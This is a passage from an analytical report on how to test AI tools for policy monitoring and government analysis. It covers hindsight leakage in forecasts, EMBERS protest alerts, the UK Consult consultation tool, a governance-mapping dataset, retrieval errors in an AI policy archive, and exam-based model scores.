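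Forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w, from 0 to 1, is how strongly the leaked answer pulls the forecast toward the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model that hasn't seen the answer gives a new rule a 40% chance and the regulator adopts it, the squared error is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three-quarters. With w = 0.3, the error falls by about half.

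The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because models know more about the period close to their cutoff. So a gap in scores doesn't prove leakage, and leakage can occur without a gap. One remedy is to compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. In Zhang and Stadie's theoretical account, leakage is largest for events that surprised forecasters and received heavy coverage, and the makers of a scanning tool would most want to advertise its success on those events.

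Instructions and date filters offer limited protection against a model using later information. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested models on the order of historical facts they already knew, and its results cast doubt on whether telling a model to ignore later events works. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that later material gets past date filters on searches because the dates attached to web pages are unreliable. Pages also change after publication, so *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) recommends searching records preserved as they stood at the time.

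However, models can score poorly even with hindsight. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems a research topic that had become prominent by 2024, such as large language models, and asked for at least ten early research directions that had led to it. The answer key held 66 directions that were rare at first and then grew quickly. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of 10.1%, and its top ten answers covered 18.5% of the directions. Some of the models had training data from after 2023, which could only have helped them. All of them were also given the topic that had succeeded, which a real scanner wouldn't know.

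The scoring was strict. One judge thought 57% of a sample of unmatched answers were plausible early signals, and another thought 49% were. But plausible is a low standard, because most weak signals look plausible and come to nothing. One system's coverage rose from 6.6% with no searches to 18.2% with eight rounds of searching, then fell to 10.4% with no limit on searching.

### Alerts that outsiders scored

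The best forward test among these studies predates modern language models and concerns protests. EMBERS, a system funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. Each alert gave a date, a city, the group protesting, the reason and a probability (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*). The system emailed alerts automatically, and the date of the email counted as the forecast date. Analysts at MITRE, an independent organisation, compiled a list of actual protests from newspapers and scored the alerts against it each month.

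An alert could match an event only if EMBERS sent it before the press reported the event, and each alert could match only one event. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that by month 36 precision was 0.87, recall was 0.79 and the average lead time was 9.8 days. In 2013 EMBERS produced nearly twice as many perfect alerts as a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the previous three months.

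EMBERS did best when people announced their plans. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68% of its alerts came from a component that looked for calls to protest, and EMBERS missed the start of the unrest. It also badly underestimated the Brazilian protests of March 2015, after a software change left it worse at reading dates in Portuguese. The team could trace that failure because it had a record of every alert.

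Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test of human scanners in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, checking 338 health technologies that a Spanish programme had flagged between 2016 and 2023. Of those from the programme's main sources, 31% later had a full official assessment, each three years after being flagged. This is a useful benchmark, but flagging a technology may have helped it get assessed, and the summary doesn't count the important technologies that the scanners missed.

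Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, found that their tool could cut manual reading by about 65% while keeping 95% of the relevant items. The saving fell to about 20% when they added a rule for deciding when to stop reading. The relevant items were those that people had selected for earlier scans, so the test measures whether the tool agrees with those people, not whether their choices were right. O’Keefe and Marshall (2025), in *OP56 Comparing Large Language Models For Horizon Scanning*, compared 25 models by features, such as whether an organisation can run them on its own computers. In Brazil, *Assessment Method for Generative AI Technology in Foresight and Policy Design* asked foresight and AI experts how far they trusted an assistant's analysis of electoral, environmental and labour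 law. Experts can spot bad arguments in such an analysis, but they can't yet know whether its predictions will come true.

### Monthly snapshots of a public debate

TRACE is a public website that tests AI analysis on education debates in England, Scotland and the Republic of Ireland. Its home page and its pages on topics and snapshots don't name an operator, even though the project is about trust in evidence. According to TRACE's *What is discussed*, the project grouped 9,367 documents from 63 sources into 138 topics, which one researcher named.

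TRACE produces a monthly snapshot for each country by having a language model summarise up to 400 documents. A script then removes quotations and most names that it can't find in those documents. TRACE's *Monthly LLM snapshots* states that nobody has independently compared a snapshot with the full sample, and warns against ever using one as evidence for a decision.

The sampling rule also makes the snapshots unsuitable for early warning. The model receives the 20 most typical documents from each of the 20 largest topics, so each month's snapshot omits 55 of England's 75 topics. A new development would usually appear in a small topic or in an unusual document within a large one. TRACE stores every output, however, so outsiders could later score any predictions in the snapshots, provided it also recorded when the model wrote each output.

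### A fair test for AI governance

None of these projects recorded a language model's alerts about AI governance and scored them later. A published test of that kind may exist elsewhere, but a monitoring team could also run its own:

1. Save dated copies of a fixed list of sources every week, so that later edits can't leak in.
2. Use a model that can't know the outcome. An open-weight model is the safest choice for past events, because a file downloaded in August can't contain September's news.
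3. Let the model, an experienced human scanner and a keyword count each submit ten alerts a month from the same archive. The keyword count flags the phrases whose use has grown fastest over three months.
4. Write every alert in the same form, saying who will do what by which date and how likely it is.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the alerts list the developments that actually occurred, as MITRE did.
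6. Have two people who don't know the source of each alert match it to at most one development.

The limit of ten matters because a tool that sends hundreds of alerts will get some right by luck. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes weak signals as ambiguous and often slow to become clear, so without a deadline, a failed alert can always be excused as "still emerging".

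The team can then use the matches to calculate precision, recall and lead time, which is the number of days between the alert and the first public report of the event. Scoring 30 alerts a month at ten minutes each would take each scorer five hours.

One month of alerts would reveal very little about whether the model is better than a human scanner. If the human were right 31% of the time, as in Spain, and the model 45%, ten alerts each would give a margin of error of about 42 points on the difference. A year of alerts would reduce it to about 12 points, just enough to detect the 14-point difference. The true margin would be wider, because several alerts may depend on the same event.

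### Outside assessors as a test case

Suppose a scanner had filed these alerts on October 1, 2026, after the September pledges and the White House accord but before any company had announced its arrangements.

| Alert | Result by December 5 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will give an outside evaluator's staff employee-like access by December 31 | Hit, October 15 | 14 days |
| OpenAI will do the same by December 31 | Partial hit, November 16, because access varies and is narrower | 46 days |
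| The White House will set a deadline for the accord's audits by December 31 | Hit, December 3 | 63 days |
| All six companies in the accord will have hired an external auditor by December 31 | Too early to score | None yet |
| A developer outside the accord will let assessors in by March 31, 2027 | Too early to score | None yet |
| AI companies are becoming more open to inspection | Impossible to score, with no company, action or date | None |

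The first two alerts repeat public promises, like alerts about protests that organisers had advertised. They are useful reminders, but a keyword count would probably have flagged the subject by then too. The scorers should therefore report alerts about announced plans separately. The fifth alert goes beyond the promises, so it would be the most impressive hit.

An early alert had to come by about September 1, before the pledges. A scanner could reasonably have predicted from METR's earlier pilot that one leading developer would give outside evaluators employee-level access by the end of the year. An alert on September 1 would have come 44 days before Anthropic's announcement but less than two weeks before Altman's pledge, so the team has to decide beforehand whether a promise or its fulfilment counts as the event.

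Anyone who reruns the September test now knows that outside assessors became important. The prompt should therefore ask for the ten most likely developments across AI governance, without mentioning assessors, and the scorers should count all ten. If only the alert about assessors came true, the tool's precision was 10%.

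## Consultation analysis and policy research inside government

Governments mostly use language models for less ambitious tasks than forecasting a regulator's next move. UK officials use a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, in which the government asks for comments on a proposal before deciding what to do. This resembles monitoring because the tool has to find the themes in thousands of short texts and count how often each appears. A consultation on an AI bill would be handled the same way.

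The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built and evaluates Consult. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first evaluation of Consult during a live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as botox and fillers.

### From responses to themes

Without Consult, a team usually reads some of the responses, draws up a list of themes, learns to apply the list, and then reads everything. Consult divides the work differently:

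1. The program groups all the responses to a question, drafts a long list of themes and condenses it into a shorter one.
2. Officials read both lists with example responses, and ask an engineer to merge, split, add or rename themes until everyone signs off.
3. A language model assigns themes to each response. It can also choose "Other" or "No Reason Given".
4. An official sees each response beside its themes and corrects them by ticking boxes.

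The second step lets officials fit the themes to the decision they have to make. The Scottish team, for example, split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each characteristic. But the four officials involved found the step exhausting, and it got no easier with practice. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the step would not scale well.

### How often officials agreed

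Six Scottish reviewers then checked the assigned themes and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult's average F1 score against their final choices was 0.76. The share left unchanged was higher in later evaluations. According to the Incubator's *Insights* page, it was 73% in a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. It was 64 to 69% for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales.

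Two groups of experts checked Consult's work for the Water Commission. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The fair comparison with 55% is Consult's agreement with each group separately, which was 64 to 69%, because the 83% figure gives Consult two chances to match.

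Consult still does better, but the test favours it because both groups started from its suggestions. When two people independently correct the same draft, their versions are often closer to the draft than to each other, because they make different corrections.

If Consult's draft answers were bad, the two groups of reviewers would have made many of the same corrections, but the published percentages show that they rarely did. Consult matched one group on 64% of responses, the other on 69%, and at least one of them on 83%, so it matched both on about 50%. The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so they agreed on a different answer from Consult's on only about 5%. This is reassuring if the reviewers read carefully, but reviewers who accepted most suggestions without much thought would produce the same figure. Experts shown GPT-4's topics for Indian policy interviews did drift towards those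 topics.

The Scottish reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. Responses that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which takes about 12 seconds to read. That leaves perhaps 8 to 18 seconds to compare the response with a list of 10 to 18 themes, which is enough to notice a wrong theme but probably not always enough to notice a missing one. Having people code a few hundred responses without seeing Consult's suggestions would show how much this matters.

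### Whether the ranking changed

Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, and that the reviewers' corrections had a negligible effect on the rankings. Themes moved 0.4 to 1.25 places on average, depending on the question, but in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places.

The evaluation gives the second question as an example, reporting that its top three themes did not change. They were the same three themes, but the first two swapped places. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the reviewers' corrections gave 250 for A and 329 for B. A minister who relied on Consult alone would have been wrong about which theme people mentioned most.

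Theme A accounted for 84 of the 148 labels that reviewers removed, and theme B for 70 of the 216 that they added. Across all ten themes, reviewers kept about 85% of Consult's labels, and Consult had found about 79% of the labels in their final version. Checking a small sample for each large theme before the full run would probably have exposed the problem with theme A, and a clearer definition might have fixed it.

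### Minority views and organised campaigns

Ranking themes by frequency can hide a rare but important comment. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. If only 20 clinics had pointed out that a proposed rule was unworkable, their point would have appeared in less than 1% of responses. Even if Consult had labelled every response correctly, the theme would have ranked near the bottom.

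Consult was also much worse at handling comments that didn't fit the list. Reviewers used "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times, so Consult found at most 6% of those cases. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when their reason was not on the list.

Not all of the 793 were new themes. Reviewers also used "Other" for negative comments they couldn't place, and sometimes when they had overlooked an existing theme. When they went back to these responses, they often found a theme on Consult's original long list that would have covered them. Makinson and colleagues therefore suggest keeping more of the long list. This should help with themes the tool has already found, but it won't help with a comment so unusual that it never formed a theme.

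Organised campaigns can make a view look more common than it is. Suppose 300 people raise theme X, 200 raise theme Y, and a campaign then sends 500 copies of a letter about Y. Even if Consult labelled every response correctly, Y would lead by 700 to 300. Officials can easily find identical letters and report the ranking with and without them. The letters would be much harder to spot if a language model had reworded each copy.

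The government's main answer to both concerns is that people still read some submissions in full. According to the UK government, the Independent Water Commission's team reviewed stakeholders' responses manually. The commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* has separate entries for two campaign groups, Surfers Against Sewage and WildFish. The Scottish Government also spoke to stakeholders outside the consultation. This works well for groups that officials already know about, but less well for a few people with an unusual problem and no organisation to represent them.

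The benefits evaluation found no evidence of bias, and the 144 members of the public who discussed Consult in sessions with the charity Nesta strongly supported it, partly because people check its work. But the Incubator evaluated its own tool. Consult's code is public, so outsiders could repeat the evaluations if they had the consultation responses. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* (2025) reports that a minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the Water Commission, not the government, would decide whether to publish its submissions.

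### Time and cost

Consult sorted the Water Commission's 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds per response, 22 hours would cover about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total. The rest were probably counted without anyone checking their themes. That is sensible if the checked responses were a random sample and the errors were small. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking every response, but said they needed more confidence in the tool first.

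Checking every response takes a lot of time, even at about 19 seconds each. In the benefits consultation, 125 reviewers assessed over 85,000 responses at that speed, which comes to roughly 450 hours.

The government hopes to save officials 75,000 days a year of analysing consultation responses, which it values at £20 million. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an Incubator page, estimates that the government spends about £20 million a year on this analysis, so the target assumes that almost all of the manual work will disappear, which seems unlikely. When the Incubator's software sorted 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials found the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write their report.

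Departments are adopting Consult anyway. It has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and the Government Digital Service plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing, according to *Innovation and prototyping*. English councils have piloted a similar tool, PlanAI, for comments on local development plans. In MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster Local Plan consultation analysis* (2026), one participant whose council had 3,000 comments to process called the tool "not a replacement for officer expertise".

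### How foresight teams use AI

Consult works on a fixed set of documents, with a person involved at each stage. Foresight teams, which help governments and companies prepare for possible futures, use AI with fewer rules. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 practitioners from 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI, and of these, 69% used it for trend analysis or clustering, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning.

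Respondents reported that AI handles low-probability signals and possible disruptions poorly, which horizon scanning is meant to find. The most common benefit they named was saving time (39%), while only 7% named better quality or scope. For the majority who used AI for simple research tasks, the saving was about 10 to 15%, so an hour or so of extra checking per day could cancel it out.

Survey respondents' most common worry about AI was unreliable or shallow output (30%), followed by hidden sources and reasoning (12%) and biased data (10%). Only 27% of those using AI said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it. In the private sector, 93% thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector. The gap may reflect confidence as much as skill, since the survey didn't test anyone's skills.

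The respondents came from three professional networks, so they may be more interested in new methods than most officials. The survey is good evidence of what these practitioners do and worry about, but it can't show whether the trends they found with AI were real.

### Checking every record, or answering from an archive

Two research projects on AI policy show how much the method matters. The first, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), recorded what 20 jurisdictions require of general-purpose AI. "Middle powers" here means places such as Japan, Brazil and the UK that have influence over AI but host no developer of the most advanced models.

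Claude Opus searched laws and guidance for relevant provisions and proposed codes for each. It assisted with 471 of the 587 records, and researchers extracted the other 116 by hand. A researcher compared every proposed provision with the original text and confirmed or corrected every field. Two researchers had to validate any model-assisted record flagged as low-confidence, and no low-confidence records remained at publication. Outside experts reviewed the findings for all 20 jurisdictions, and their judgement overrode the model's output.

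The flag is useful only to the extent that it identifies doubtful records. The paper's description of its method doesn't give how many records were flagged or how many codes researchers changed. These figures would show whether errors were concentrated in the flagged records, and a team copying the workflow should record them. The researchers also used three versions of Claude Opus, so it would help to know whether the correction rate changed between them.

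A provision the model never proposed is harder to catch. Schwab and colleagues dealt with this partly by recording absences. They marked a topic as a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every type of source for that jurisdiction and an outside expert had found nothing to add. If the search was incomplete, they recorded "coverage uncertain". Their 205 confirmed absences are therefore more informative than blanks in a database, though a better search could still overturn some.

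The experts also corrected a misleading impression left by accurate coding. None of Japan's 25 provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law, which suggests that the country relies on voluntary advice. But a Japanese interviewee explained that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their coding could not have discovered this. A more accurate model would also have missed it, because the information wasn't in the documents.

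The second project is Purdue University's question-answering system for the AGORA archive. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*. A retriever finds relevant passages, and Mistral-7B writes an answer from them. The team retrained both parts and tested different combinations on 300 questions about AI policy.

| System | Answer accuracy |
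|---|---|
| Mistral without documents | 0.58 |
| Original retriever and Mistral | 0.61 |
| Retrained retriever, original Mistral | 0.58 |
| Original retriever, retrained Mistral | 0.60 |
| Both parts retrained | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 0.78 |

Retraining improved the retriever by some measures. In the best version, the average score for how high the first relevant passage ranked rose from 0.64 to 0.75. But the system gives the language model the top 20 passages, and the retrained versions found only 48 to 51% of the relevant passages within those 20, compared with 59% for the original.

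That may explain why the answers didn't improve, though the test also favoured the original retriever, because annotators had labelled only passages from its top 50. The differences between the Mistral systems are small enough to be mostly chance. GPT-5.4 did much better from memory alone, but the study didn't test it with the archive, and its memory would be least useful for the newest laws.

The system's errors when documents were missing are a clearer warning. The archive had nothing on the public sector's role in South Korea's adoption of AI, so when asked about it, the system retrieved passages from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia and presented their contents as South Korean policy. In another case, a retriever returned a West Virginia bill for a question about Virginia. A policy expert also found an answer that wrongly described Turkey's AI strategy as sorting systems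 by risk.

Schwab and colleagues' workflow would have recorded the South Korean case as "coverage uncertain" until someone searched further. A question-answering system could follow a similar rule and return no answer when none of the retrieved passages come from the right country. Mathur and colleagues warn against using such a tool for high-stakes policy analysis until it has passed sufficient quality checks.

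### The CRAFT principles against these cases

The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026, are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

| Principle | What it asks | How it applies here |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People decide what the model does and can still do the work without it | Scottish officials reshaped Consult's themes, but departments that stop sorting by hand may lose the skill |
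| Rigour | People check output against original sources | Schwab and colleagues checked every record, while the Water Commission's experts had time for about 7% of responses |
| Accountability | A named person answers for each decision the model contributed to | One researcher covered each of the 20 jurisdictions, while six Scottish reviewers split the responses, so none of them saw the whole |
| Fairness | People look for groups and views that the model under-represents | Consult rarely used "Other", which reviewers used for some themes missing from the list |
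| Transparency | Users disclose the model's role, in more detail when it affects the substance | The 20-jurisdiction dataset records the model's role in each entry, and Consult's code is public |

The principles identify real weaknesses in each case, but they don't set a standard for how good a tool has to be. Checking for rigour catches a wrong theme or an invented law, but it doesn't directly require anyone to search for what the model left out. The fairness principle comes closer because it requires policymakers to look beyond the model for missing perspectives, but a missing law or an unnoticed trend may have nothing to do with an under-represented group.

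Transparency is the easiest principle to satisfy. The Purdue team published its code, its errors and a warning, but its system still attributed other countries' policies to South Korea. Disclosure can keep readers from relying on a wrong answer, but it doesn't correct the answer. Fourie and colleagues followed their own advice by disclosing that a language model helped them collect sources and draft their summary table. They verified the sources they used, but that check can't show whether the model missed better ones.

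A department could turn the principles into a test by setting numerical thresholds before it buys a tool. For Consult, these might be the minimum share of "Other" responses it must find and the largest acceptable change in a theme's rank. Officials would then know in advance which results should stop them from using it.

### What exam scores measure

Some buyers may look at exam results instead. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which certifies privacy and AI governance professionals. Without access to documents, the models averaged 89% on 99 multiple-choice questions about AI governance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 93.9%, and nine of the ten models scored above 83%, the level the study treats as a definite pass.

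For each question, the models had to choose from four options, one of which was right. A monitor has to decide whether there is anything to report, and the documents usually contain nothing new. The exam therefore doesn't measure false alarms, and a model could score 94% and still report trends in shuffled data. It also doesn't measure how well a model finds documents, because each question supplies everything needed except background knowledge.

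Exams also test knowledge that experts already agree on, which doesn't yet include emerging patterns. Across all parts of the four exams, the models scored lowest on evolving or emerging technologies in the exam for privacy technologists, averaging 46%. That part had only 11 questions, so this is weak evidence that models do worse on emerging topics.

Knowing a subject also doesn't ensure that a model will apply a definition correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 90% on the AI governance exam, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 still overused the MIT project's "governance failure" category. Witherspoon and colleagues acknowledge that the exams don't cover all of the work and judgment the job requires. The scores are useful for ruling out models that don't know the basic terms, which may include the smallest one tested, at 73%. The other nine all scored between 85 and 94%, so a team choosing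 among them would learn more from a validation sample of its own documents, made up mostly of irrelevant ones.
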